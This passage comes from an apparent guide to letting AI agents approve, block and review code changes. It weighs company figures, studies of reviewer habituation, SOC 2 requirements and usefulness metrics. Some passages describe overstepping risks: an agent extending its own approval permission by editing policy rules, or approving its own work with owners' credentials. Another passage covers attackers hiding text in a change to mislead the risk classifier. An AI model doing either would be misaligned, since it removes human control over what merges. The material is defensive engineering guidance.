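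GitHub and Anthropic offer customers similar permissions. Anthropic's approval product is part of Claude Ship, a suite of agents that review code, fix pull requests and approve them under a team's policy. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, reported its beta launch in November.

| Team or product | What an agent may approve alone | Result | Compared with |
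|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code team | Changes that a classifier assigns to the "no person" tier | Share of reverted changes fell by more than 40% from June to September | The team's own earlier changes |
| Vercel | Changes that a model labels low-risk, with fewer than 100 files and no protected paths | 58% of pull requests merged without human review; 0 of 671 reverted | 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed, 2 of them reverted |
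| Intercom | Small changes that pass a set of specialised checks | Over 19% of pull requests approved automatically; no reverts in a pilot of more than 100 | No similar group of human-approved changes |
| PyTorch's GreenLight | Low-risk changes by maintainers who can already approve changes to those files | No figures in PyTorch's plan | None |
| Claude Ship | Whatever the team's policy file allows | No figures in Anthropic's guide | None |
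| Copilot | Changes to file paths that an administrator has chosen | No figures in GitHub's announcement | None |

Vercel's comparison is the most informative because both groups had the same risk label, but it is too small to settle much. Both reverts were in the reviewed group, which would happen by chance about 19% of the time if skipping review made no difference. Vercel calculates an upper bound of 0.6% for the revert rate without review, which is higher than the 0.39% it observed with review, so skipping review could still do some harm. The groups were also not randomly assigned. Engineers could ask for a review, and 43% of low-risk pull requests got one. Engineers were presumably more likely to ask when they felt unsure about a change.

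Vercel's reviewers requested changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. If every request concerned a real defect, review caught a defect in about one of every 110 pull requests. A half-hour review that saves 40 hours per defect caught would need to catch one in every 80 to be worthwhile. But if Vercel included unreviewed pull requests in the total, the rate among reviewed ones was about 2.1%, enough to justify review on the same assumptions. Catching a defect in a marketing page or a style sheet would often save far less than 40 hours, which favours Vercel's decision.

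The wait for a first review of large, high-risk pull requests also fell, from 24.7 hours to 9, presumably because reviewers had fewer other pull requests to read.

Vercel's classifier, a Gemini model, judges how much harm a change could do, not whether the code works. It reads the diff, title and description and has no tools. In the shop's case, the diff would show that `discount_rate` now returns None, but not the checkout page that crashes as a result. The classifier labels a change low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the diff. It flagged 92% of security changes and 93% of changes affecting data integrity as high-risk, so up to 8% of security changes could merge with no reviewer unless one of the fixed rules stopped them.

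An attacker could also try to influence the classifier through text hidden in the change. Vercel removes invisible characters from what the model reads, never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors, and tests three kinds of attack every time it deploys the system. It describes the worst case as one low-risk pull request getting approved, which is too optimistic, because an attacker would try to get a high-risk change labelled low-risk.

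### Results that compare the wrong groups

Intercom's most striking figures compare changes by who wrote them, not who approved them. The company reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. On the frontend, the figures were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom attributes the difference to its automated pipeline. But agents drive over 93% of its pull requests and the pipeline approves only about 19%, so people probably approved roughly four fifths of the AI-written changes. The low revert rate could owe as much to those people as to the AI reviewer. Human-written changes are also now a small minority at Intercom and may be unusually difficult.

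The pilot tested automatic approval on about 100 changes and none were reverted, but the true revert rate could still be as high as 3%. Intercom also reports that downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled, but these figures cover the whole company during a period when it changed much more than its approval process.

Intercom's agent refuses to approve large pull requests and asks the author to split them, which helps because small changes are easier to understand and undo. However, each part may look harmless even when the combination is not. The shop's developer could have put the new return value in one pull request and the cart page in another, and neither diff would have included the checkout page. A reviewer of split changes should therefore also see the earlier parts.

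On the Claude Code team, a classifier assigns each change to a risk tier that determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Some paths always require human approval. Wang says the goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents.

The fall in the team's revert rate is encouraging, but it covers all the tiers together. The number of merged pull requests more than doubled over the same four months, so the mix of changes may have shifted towards smaller or simpler ones. Better models, tests or release methods could also have lowered the rate. A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer faults for users. If merges exactly doubled and the rate fell by 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20%.

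The blogger paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, objects that every AI reviewer in this process is Claude, so they may all miss the same bugs. In paddo's own projects, another company's model reviewed changes 51 times after Claude had reviewed them, and found a serious bug in 29 of those reviews. But the reviews covered only a few changes, one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29, and some of the bugs were introduced in commits made after Claude's review. The count is still a good reason to try a second model before removing the human reviewer, though it doesn't estimate how often Claude approves a bad change.

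### Permissions by author, path and policy

PyTorch's May plan limits automatic approval to changes from maintainers who already have the right to approve changes to the files in question. Its stated aim is to remove friction from changes that are easy to review without lowering the standard for merging. The plan also says that when AI-written code takes the place of hand-written code, a person should read every line and take responsibility for it. If maintainers follow that norm, GreenLight replaces only the second human reader. A team that copied GreenLight for changes written by unattended agents would have no human reader for those changes.

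Copilot's approvals are off by default, and administrators can allow them for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository. Within a repository, they can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. New commits cancel any approval it has given. Path rules are easy to understand and leave little room for dispute, but they don't account for what a change affects. The shop's discount function and checkout page are in different files, so a rule about the first doesn't protect the second.

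Claude Ship's policy file allows more detailed rules. Each rule specifies the paths it covers, how many people must approve and whether Claude may approve. A rule can also depend on facts such as the number of changed lines or the author, or on a model's answer to a question such as how risky the change is. When several rules match a change, the strictest one applies.

Anthropic warns of several ways these settings can let a change merge without the review a team expects. The author can count as one of the required people, so a rule that requires one person may be satisfied without anyone else looking at the change. If the rule requires no people, a change written by a bot can merge without any human involvement. The policy doesn't block any merges until someone makes the Claude Approvals check required on GitHub. A team should test its policy with one pull request for each of these cases.

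### The power to block

An agent that may block changes but not approve them adds a safeguard without removing any, so blocking is a safer first permission than approval, as long as people can overrule the agent. OpenAI has given an AI reviewer the power to block its engineers' code, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026).

A wrong block is also easier to notice than a wrong approval, because an author who can't merge will complain within hours, while a defect can stay hidden for weeks. The cost of that wrong block determines how sure the agent has to be. Blocking is worthwhile when the probability that the change is bad exceeds

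```
C_block / (C_block + C_escape)
```

C_block is the time lost when the agent blocks a good change. If a colleague can overrule the agent and the interruption lasts one hour, the threshold for a 40-hour defect is 1/41, or 2.4%. If the author has to spend 20 hours disputing the block, the threshold rises to 33%. A quick way to appeal therefore lets a team use a much more sensitive reviewer.

When open findings block a merge, as they do on the Claude Code team, the reviewer and the author's agent can go through many rounds, with the reviewer finding a new problem after each fix. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code rather than the change. According to paddo, the team's reviewer now stops after three rounds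 and asks the author to rethink the change.

An agent that can block merges should also not block a change over old bugs unless the change makes them worse. Otherwise, the next person to edit a neglected file has to fix all its old bugs before merging. The agent can report those bugs separately, without blocking the merge.

### Introducing automatic approval in stages

A team can begin by having the agent record shadow verdicts, which have no effect. Vercel ran its classifier this way first and spent about three weeks changing the prompt before the results were accurate enough. It then showed the labels to engineers, who could report mistakes, and only afterwards let the agent approve anything. Claude Approvals has an "observe mode" that shows on the pull request what a policy would have decided. Human reviewers may review less carefully when they see that the agent would approve, so a team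 that wants an independent comparison should hide the verdict until they have finished.

The decision at this stage depends mainly on how often people catch a defect in a change that the agent would have approved. With the costs in the first example, the shop can stop human review of a type of change if people catch a defect in fewer than 1 in 80 such changes. If they catch none in 240 changes, the upper bound on the rate is 1.25%, which just meets the limit. If they catch one, the shop needs about 380 changes to reach the same bound. Defects that both the agent and the person miss don't count here, because human review would not have stopped them. They belong in the verdict test, so that the next version of the agent can learn to catch them.

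Next, the agent can approve one narrow type of change. For the shop, this would be changes to display text made by regular employees in a few folders, with limits on lines changed and on approvals per day. The shop should keep sending a random share of these changes to a person before the merge, which gives it the fair comparison that Meta lacks. To have a good chance of detecting that skipping human review doubles the revert rate from 1% to 2%, it needs about 2,300 changes in each group.

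Audits show sooner whether the agent was right to approve changes. A person reviews a random sample of its approvals after they merge, as carefully as if the decision were still open. At 200 approvals a week and 30 minutes per review, auditing a tenth of them takes 10 hours, while reviewing them all would take 100. The sample has to be random, because engineers who pick what to audit will choose the changes that already look suspicious. They can check those as well, but should count them separately.

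Meta's deferred review is a useful step between reviewing everything and auditing a sample. The author merges without waiting, and a colleague reads the change later. This saves no reviewing time. A defect can also reach users before anyone reads the code, so deferred review suits changes that are easy to undo.

The team should decide before it starts what would make it withdraw the permission. Vercel planned to end its experiment if the revert rate tripled from 1.7% to 5.1%, if rollbacks (returns to an earlier release) tripled, or if engineers came to oppose it. The first condition alone would have been too loose. People had reverted only 0.39% of reviewed low-risk changes, so reverts among low-risk changes could have risen more than tenfold without triggering it. Vercel also set a 1% limit for changes that skipped review, which is a much better threshold. RADAR withdraws the permission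 from individual runbooks, since a single incident in 60 days ends a runbook's clean record.

The shop could suspend automatic approval for a type of change in any of these cases:

- Audits find two defects in one week. If the agent's rate were exactly at the limit of one in 80, this would happen by chance in only about 3% of weeks with 20 audits.
- An approved change causes an incident that a human reviewer would clearly have prevented.
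- The share of changes that the agent approves rises sharply without an obvious reason.
- Somebody changes the agent's model, instructions or tools.

In the last case, the agent can go back to shadow verdicts while the team repeats its tests. According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case and drops any change to its reviewer that doesn't raise the score.

The rules for automatic approval need protection too, since an agent that can approve changes to them can extend its own permission. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a team that treats its classification criteria and the script that applies them as high-risk code, so a person other than the author must approve any change to either. Claude Approvals reads the policy from the default branch, which prevents a pull request from loosening the rules that apply to it. But anyone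 who can merge a policy file into that branch can turn the product on, so a team should require human approval for changes to that file before writing the first rule.

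## What a human approval adds

When the shop's payments engineer approves a change, they may do up to five things: look for defects, check that the change solves the right problem, take responsibility for it, learn how the code works, and satisfy a rule that nobody may ship code alone.

Finding defects may be a smaller part of code review than developers think. In a 2013 Microsoft study cited in *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026), developers said finding defects was their main reason for reviewing code, but only 14% of the 570 review comments classified were about defects. Others shared context, taught something or suggested a better approach.

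| Job | What an agent can take over | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Catch defects | Most of the reading | Defects that depend on facts outside the code, such as plans to reissue discount codes |
| Check that it is the right change | Comparing the change with a written request or plan | Deciding whether the request was a good idea |
| Take responsibility | Recording who approved what, and why | Answering for the result |
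| Spread knowledge | Explaining the code to anyone who asks | Learning it |
| Keep duties separate | Refusing a merge that lacks the right approvals | Being the second person, if the rule requires one |

### An experiment with expert developers

*CRBugBench* based its combined detection rate for people and agents on the assumption that people review just as well after reading an agent's comments. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, an experiment published in November 2024, tested this. Its 29 participants, 28 of them professional developers, averaged 11.4 years of programming experience. They reviewed small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted 48 problems, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and faulty logic.

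The researchers compared 72 reviews, 24 in each of three groups. In the first group, reviewers worked without help. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which ran GPT-4. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers told participants that AI had generated this last review, but had written it themselves and used ChatGPT only to rephrase it.

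| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Total time (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The GPT-4 review led people to report more problems, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted problems an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's other findings an average of 1.6. People found no more of the planted problems with GPT-4's help than without it. It also saved them no time, and neither time spent nor confidence differed significantly.

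GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If people had then searched as well as those who worked alone, and independently of what GPT-4 had found, the final reviews would have contained about 71%. They actually contained 50%, so people added little. This comparison is rough, because some problems are easy for everyone to find. The experiment was also small, and its margin of error means a GPT-4 review could have changed a 50% chance of finding a planted problem to anything between 33% and 66%.

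GPT-4 is now an old model, and the researchers gave it a one-sentence prompt, so the group given the complete review is a better guide to what happens with a strong AI reviewer. By keeping the correct findings, people in that group reported nearly every planted problem, but they still had to check each comment and were no faster. They also reported about 5.6 other problems per review, so they had not stopped reading. A better agent should therefore help people catch more bugs, but may not make human review any quicker.

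### Do reviewers become more lenient?

Each review in the experiment took about an hour or less, so the experiment could not show habits that form over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests in public GitHub projects between January and July 2025. Overall, the share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

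Yu and colleagues think reviewers probably got used to approving AI-written code and inspected it less. They found that pull requests stayed about the same size and approvals rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the date. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

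Other explanations could still account for much of the change:

- **The code may have improved.** All the main agents received updates in 2025, and the study did not measure code quality. A reviewer who finds fewer problems will approve more and comment less, even when reading as carefully as before.
- **Experience and date are hard to separate.** A person's later reviews also have later dates, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer.
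- **The human-written changes may have become harder.** If teams gave routine work to agents, the changes that people still wrote would have been more difficult to approve.
- **Other agents may have commented first.** *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that only 8.1% of the reviewed agent-written pull requests in its sample had reviews from people alone. People may have had less left to point out.

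The median wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time before anyone opened the change, and nobody measured how long people spent reading.

A follow-up study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), weakens the case that scrutiny is declining. It used the same data and confirmed the rise in approvals, but described it as small. It found no significant decline in how varied comments were, how specific they were about the code or how likely they were to suggest an action. Average comment length also barely changed. The paper suggests that defect rates after merging would be the cleanest test, but the data don't include them.

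Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company where the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled as AI came to write about 90% of them. After adjusting for author, month and size, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes and merged at the same rate. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), studies disagree about whether reviewers accept agent-written changes more or less often than human-written ones. These comparisons don't show whether the same person becomes more lenient over time.

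Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* reported trusting AI-written changes less at first and being more likely to withhold approval from them when unsure. Reviewers may believe this about themselves and still become less careful after seeing many good changes. The rise in approvals is therefore a reason for a team to check its own reviews, but it doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped reading the changes.

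### When a clean AI review is taken as proof

Some trust in the agent is reasonable. In the shop's verdict test, the chance that a change was bad fell from 5% before the agent's review to 1.3% after the agent approved it. Over-reliance begins when the human reviewer treats its approval as proof that the change is safe. The remaining bugs are the ones the agent missed, so a person who looks only where the agent looked will probably miss them too.

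Suppose the agent approves 770 changes, of which 10 are bad, and a person must also approve each one. If the person catches half of the bad changes, five get through. If the person only glances at the agent's summary and catches a tenth, nine get through, and the history still shows two approvals for each. At five minutes per glance, the team spends about 64 hours to catch one bad change. If an escaped defect takes up 40 hours of the team's time, the team would be better off without the second approval.

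Careful half-hour reviews of all 770 changes would also take more time than they saved (385 hours against 200), so the team should keep them for riskier code such as payments.

Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests seemingly on a coding agent's approval alone, and that code quality suffers. Lamb works on Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine, and gives no figures. Reviewers also approved code carelessly before AI review. Jain (2026), in *How to Kill the Code Review*, describes rubber-stamp approvals and skimmed 500-line diffs at every engineering organisation Jain had talked to.

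### Getting a real second opinion

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* recommends that people inspect the code themselves before reading the AI review. A team could enforce this by hiding the agent's comments until the human reviewer has submitted a review. The reviewer would spend time on problems the agent had already found, so this suits a few high-risk changes better than routine ones.

Alternatively, the author can address the agent's findings before asking a colleague for a review. The colleague then sees the corrected code without a list of flagged lines to focus on. On the Claude Code team, according to Wang, Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before a colleague sees them. Developers interviewed for GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* cut the back-and-forth with reviewers by about a third when they ran Copilot on their own code first.

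Specific questions can also make a human review more useful. If asked only to "please review" the discount diff, the payments engineer may skim it and check that the tests passed. A question about reissued codes, like the one an agent might post for an unproven finding, makes the engineer think about how the shop works. But questions can narrow attention just as comments do, so the reviewer should also have time to look beyond them.

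*A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) cites a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco in which reviewers caught far fewer defects when they read more than 200–400 lines in one sitting or went faster than about 500 lines an hour. At 500 lines an hour, an engineer with two hours a day for reviews can read 1,000 lines. If 20 changes of 200 lines arrive each day, the engineer can read five properly or spend six minutes on each. The team would do better to have the engineer read the five riskiest and use other checks for the rest.

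Buenahora's company, Cortex, requires a person to approve every change, but its review bot labels each one with the human effort it needs, from minimal to high. The labels help people divide their time, but a wrong "minimal" label could lead them to rely too much on the bot. Someone should therefore carefully review a random sample of the changes labeled "minimal".

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing anyone who approves many changes in a row. A long run of approvals is weak evidence of carelessness, because a reviewer who rightly approves 90% of changes has a 12% chance of approving all of any given 20 consecutive changes. An audit should check whether the approved code was good. Rotation spreads knowledge, but it assigns changes to people who know the code less well.

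### Deciding whether it is the right change

Lamb still sees many AI-written changes that work as intended but miss the real problem, add something no user needs, or treat a symptom and leave its cause. Lamb notes that people write plenty of such code too. In DataFusion, several authors submitted patches that each added a special case to the way the program plans subqueries (queries inside other queries). Each patch introduced new bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting the patches and began work on a general design. An agent might have found some of those bugs, but the maintainers had to decide that the whole approach was wrong.

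An agent can check a change against people's intentions if somebody has written them down, as Anthropic's reviewer does with a project's plan. It can also point out that a plan looks unwise, but the people who run the project still have to decide what they want from it. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* reserves decisions about legal risk, security-sensitive code and product taste for human experts, and says the list is likely to change as models improve. GitHub took a firmer position in a 2025 article, which counted trade-offs in a program's architecture among the tasks that remain "stubbornly human".

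The growing number of pull requests makes this judgement harder to provide. DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. The project now limits contributors without write access to three open pull requests at a time and declines those from agents that work without meaningful human oversight. Lamb also reads pull requests that others have already approved, and requests changes far more often than before. Lamb repeatedly asked one author to read the long code comments and put them in the author's own words, and the pull request shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191.

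### Review as shared understanding

The PyTorch developer Edward Yang argues in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2025) that review within a team should mainly bring people to agree on how the system works. His example is an AI-written change full of checks for errors that can't occur. If Yang only wanted the checks removed, he could send his comments straight to Claude Code. He comments for the author's benefit, because the author either didn't read the code or disagrees about which checks are necessary. Once they agree, the author can have an agent fix such problems without involving Yang.

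On this view, an agent can take over nearly all the mechanical comments but can't replace the conversation between colleagues. Glyph, in *What Is Code Review For?*, also treats review as a social activity, but argues that teams can't rely on it to inspect the output of language models because the models are not social actors. Yang would presumably answer that a person still directs the model and can learn from the review. That answer is weaker for agents that work unattended, since there may be nobody reading the comments.

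With outside contributors, Yang gives more weight to saving maintainers' time. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, he advises maintainers to take over a promising pull request that needs only mechanical fixes and let an agent finish it, and to close unwanted ones with a brief explanation. This avoids long waits for replies, but it teaches the contributor less than Lamb's requests for an explanation. Lamb wants to spend most of his attention on people who use DataFusion and want to understand it, so the extra rounds are worthwhile for them.

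The Claude Code team accepts that nobody has a complete mental model of its codebase, according to InfoQ. Few people on any large project have one, but each part still needs somebody who understands it well enough to decide how it should change. Dropping human approvals removes one routine way to gain that knowledge. In Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, a developer whose team now needs only an AI tool's approval to merge is a little sad about the change, because reviewing was a good way to learn about unfamiliar parts of the system. A team can replace some of that learning by having people read selected changes after they merge, so that nobody has to wait for the review.

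### Who answers for the change

GitHub wrote in 2025 that the developer who clicks "Merge" is accountable for the code, whoever or whatever wrote it. GitHub has since let administrators count Copilot's approval towards the required approvals, so the developer who merges may now be the only person involved. The Claude Code team has a similar rule, "You land it, you own it." According to paddo, the team never counts an agent's approval as a person's, and still requires human approval for changes to billing, the program that installs updates, and the files that control automated checks.

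Both therefore place responsibility on whoever merges the change rather than on a separate reviewer. GitHub expects developers to understand the code they commit, whereas Osmani, a co-author of the Claude Code team's article, argues that every change needs someone who owns the decision to ship it but doesn't have to read every line. Osmani reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says that nobody reads eight times as much code carefully.

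An agent can undo a faulty change, but it can't answer to a customer or lose its job over one. A person's approval therefore has some value even if they haven't read the change closely, because being accountable gives them a reason to choose the right checks. The approval is worth much less if they can't explain the change or turn it off when it fails. When an agent writes and merges changes on a schedule, nobody approves each one, so the team has to name an owner in advance.

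### What auditors require

Separation of duties means that no one person can carry out a sensitive action alone, which guards against fraud as well as mistakes. Criterion CC8.1 of SOC 2, the audit standard Ona used for its approval records, requires changes to be approved but doesn't specify a pull request, a number of reviewers or a human approver. As quoted in G5 Cybersecurity's *COSO*, it covers how an organisation "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes". Many teams nevertheless require a second person's approval partly because they believe SOC 2 demands it.

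AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) explains that applying the criteria takes judgement. AICPA, the American accountants' institute, also lists "points of focus" for each criterion, which it revised in 2022 without changing the criteria themselves, according to EY (2022). An organisation designs its own controls to meet the criteria, and those controls have to work in practice. If the shop's written control requires a second engineer to approve every change, an agent's approval does not meet it. If the control allows an agent to approve changes to display text, the shop has to persuade its auditor that this is adequate.

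Companies have not settled whether AI approval alone is enough. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the forum of Vanta, which sells compliance software, a team considering it asks whether an auditor has accepted it for anyone else. *Can AI agents change infrastructure and stay compliant*, published by Scalr, which sells tools for managing infrastructure, says that a named person other than the author must approve. That reading is stricter than the wording of CC8.1. Ona counts an engineer's merge as the approval, which might not meet Scalr's standard if that engineer also wrote the change.

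Agents also make it harder to tell whether two people were involved. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a change, the agent opens the pull request from its own account, and the engineer approves it. The history shows an author and a different approver, but only one person took part. A team that requires two people to be involved should not let whoever requested a change approve it.

On GitHub, a bot's approval can count towards the required number of approvals. Anthropic advises teams that need a person's approval to require one from a code owner, give every file path an owner, and make sure all the owners are people. They should also cancel approvals after new commits, prevent anyone from bypassing the rules, and keep the owners' login credentials away from agents, because an agent with those credentials could approve its own work under an owner's name.

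## Measuring usefulness in daily use

Offline tests show which bugs a reviewer agent can find, but its value to a team also depends on whether people read its comments and what they do with them. The table lists common measures of usefulness, ordered from the easiest to collect to those that most directly measure real benefit.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can improve it without any benefit |
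|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Positive reactions divided by all reactions | Annoyed developers stop reacting |
| Findings marked wrong | Findings that someone marks as wrong, divided by all posted findings | Nobody bothers to mark them |
| Addressed rate | Comments after which the author changes the code, divided by all posted comments | The reviewer posts more comments with easy fixes |
| Human review time | Minutes that people spend reading, checking and discussing, per pull request opened | People skim |
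| Time to merge | Median hours from opening to merge | Developers submit more small changes |
| Escaped defects | Confirmed defects traced to merged changes, divided by merged changes | Users haven't noticed the bugs yet |
| Reverts and incidents | Reverted changes divided by merged changes, and a count of incidents traced to a change | The team merges many more trivial changes |

### Reactions and findings marked wrong

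In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported OpenAI's figures from daily use, and Anthropic published its own in March 2026.

| Company | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 52.7% led to a code change | All comments |
| OpenAI | 53% led to a code change | Comments on human-written changes |
| OpenAI | 46% led to a code change | Comments on changes written entirely by Codex |
| OpenAI | 36% received comments | Changes written entirely by Codex |
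| OpenAI | Over 80% were positive | Reactions to comments |
| Anthropic | 84% had findings | Pull requests of more than 1,000 lines |
| Anthropic | 31% had findings | Pull requests of fewer than 50 lines |
| Anthropic | Under 1% were marked incorrect | Findings |
| Anthropic | 54% had substantive review comments, up from 16% | Pull requests |

OpenAI doesn't report how many comments got a reaction. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report that engineers at Atlassian rarely clicked the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Those who click may be unusually pleased or annoyed, and people who have given up on the reviewer don't click. Reactions are more useful for comparing two versions of the same reviewer, because much of this bias affects both. When GitHub gave Copilot's reviewer a stronger model, for example, the rate of positive feedback rose by 6%, while reviews took 16% longer.

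Anthropic's engineers mark under 1% of findings as incorrect, but this doesn't establish Anthropic's conclusion that they largely agree with the reviewer. An engineer who leaves a finding unmarked may have fixed the problem, skipped the comment, or thought it was wrong and moved on. If engineers mark only 2% of findings, and half of those as incorrect, then 1% of findings are marked incorrect, however bad the other 98% are.

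The rejection rate for AI review comments depends heavily on the denominator. In the CodeRabbit data that Lin and colleagues collected, developers rejected 56.3% of the comments they replied to, but they replied to only 9%, so the rejections make up 5.3% of all comments. The true share of bad comments could be far from either figure. Developers usually don't reply to AI reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, and 85–87% of those that an AI agent started ended without a reply.

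A team can get a better estimate by choosing 100 findings at random each month and asking the pull request authors whether each was right. Answers about nearly all of a small random sample are more useful than answers about 9% of all findings.

Anthropic reports the share of pull requests that receive findings or substantive comments. These figures measure how often the reviewer posts, not whether it is right, so a reviewer that invented a problem in every pull request would score 100%.

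### The addressed rate

A code change is better evidence than a click, but researchers and companies define an "addressed" comment in very different ways. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) mainly used GitHub's "resolved" marker, which people can set without changing any code. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) relied on labels that developers at Beko, a home appliance company, had to choose. Zhong and colleagues used a much stricter test for comments that included replacement code. The pull request's author had to change the line so that it was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change had to survive until the merge.

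| Study | What counts as addressed | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cihan and colleagues | A developer labels the comment "Resolved" | 73.8% | 1,408 comments |
| Cynthia and colleagues | A person marks the discussion as resolved or says the problem is fixed | 70.7% | 53,086 comments |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | The author changes the commented line in a later commit | 38.7% | Comments from about a week in July 2025 |
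| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code is closer to the suggestion than to the original | 16.6% | 88,011 suggestions |

These studies covered different reviewers and projects, but their different definitions probably account for much of the variation in their rates. A team should therefore compare its rate only with rates that use the same definition. By Zhong and colleagues' definition, pull request authors adopted 56.5% of suggestions from humans, more than three times the rate for suggestions from AI agents.

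An overall rate can also hide poor results in a small group. If OpenAI's 52.7% combines only the two groups in its breakdown, at most about 12% of the comments were on changes written by Codex, so a sharp drop in the rate for those changes would have little effect on the overall figure.

The addressed rate doesn't measure how much each fix matters, so a reviewer can raise it by posting comments that are easy to act on. Cynthia and colleagues found that a ready-made code suggestion was the strongest predictor of whether people resolved a comment. Suggestions may save authors time, but they don't make the findings more important. Atlassian's ranker selects comments by their predicted chance of being addressed, so a higher rate after its introduction is weak evidence that the comments became more valuable.

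### When the author is also an agent

If the shop tells its coding agent to fix every review comment before a person looks, the addressed rate rises to nearly 100%, whatever the quality of the comments. If only 40% of the comments are worth acting on, 60% of the edits are unnecessary, and some may break working code. In Imbue's experiment, an agent acted on another agent's comments and the code got no better on average. An agent that correctly dismissed false alarms would do better work but have a lower addressed rate.

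The published figures don't yet show a consistent rise. OpenAI's rate was 46% for changes written by Codex and 53% for human-written ones. Zhong and colleagues found the reverse, with 30.9% of conversations about agent-written code leading to a related, merged change, compared with 24.5% for human-written code. The 30.9% figure comes from only 928 conversations, and in 94% of those, the agent was reviewing its own code. Neither dataset goes beyond 2025, so the figures may not reflect teams that now let agents handle comments unattended.

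Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer works about as well on Codex's code as on people's code. This is weak evidence, because developers may treat generated changes differently, for example by abandoning them more readily.

Fixes can also have drawbacks that the addressed rate doesn't measure. In Zhong and colleagues' data, code size and complexity increased more after authors adopted AI suggestions than after they adopted human ones. Some of the added code may have been necessary checks, but people still have to maintain it.

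A team can keep the measure useful by recording who made each fix. When measuring usefulness, Cynthia and colleagues excluded about 1,600 comments that only AI agents had resolved. For bug reports, the team can limit the count to fixes where a test fails before the fix and passes afterwards, and where someone confirms that the test checks behaviour the team wants. The team should also report the rate separately for each coding agent, because the reviewer's comments vary with the agent that wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that 35.0% of CodeRabbit's comments on Claude Code's pull requests suggested restructuring code, compared with 10.5% of those on Copilot's.

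### Human review time

The best published measurements of review time come from two randomised trials at Meta. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, tested a tool that reads a human reviewer's comment and proposes a code change to address it. The trials compared diffs with and without these proposals and tracked three times:

| Measure | First trial | Second trial |
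|---|---|---|
| Time the diff spends waiting for review or under review | +5.5% | +0.4% |
| Time reviewers spend looking at the diff | +6.7% | +1.2% |
| Total time from publication to closing | +3.0% | +0.3% |

In the first trial, review time and viewing time rose by statistically significant amounts, and Meta withdrew the tool. Reviewers were checking the AI's proposals, even though the tool was meant to help authors. Meta then collapsed the proposals for reviewers and showed them only to authors, and the second trial found no significant slowdown. An AI reviewer could also slow reviews if people feel they must check all its comments before approving.

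Meta's measure of viewing time covers only the review page, so it misses time spent reading code in an editor. It also leaves out the author's work. A team should include both, perhaps by asking a random sample of authors and reviewers how long they spent.

The number of human comments is a poor substitute for measuring reviewers' time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026, human comments per 1,000 changed lines in open-source AI research projects had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with signs of AI use and 46% on the others. People continued to review about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. Fewer comments can mean that an agent has already dealt with the problems, or that people are paying less attention.

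Counts should also exclude bots. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, review bots wrote about half of all comments.

### Time to merge

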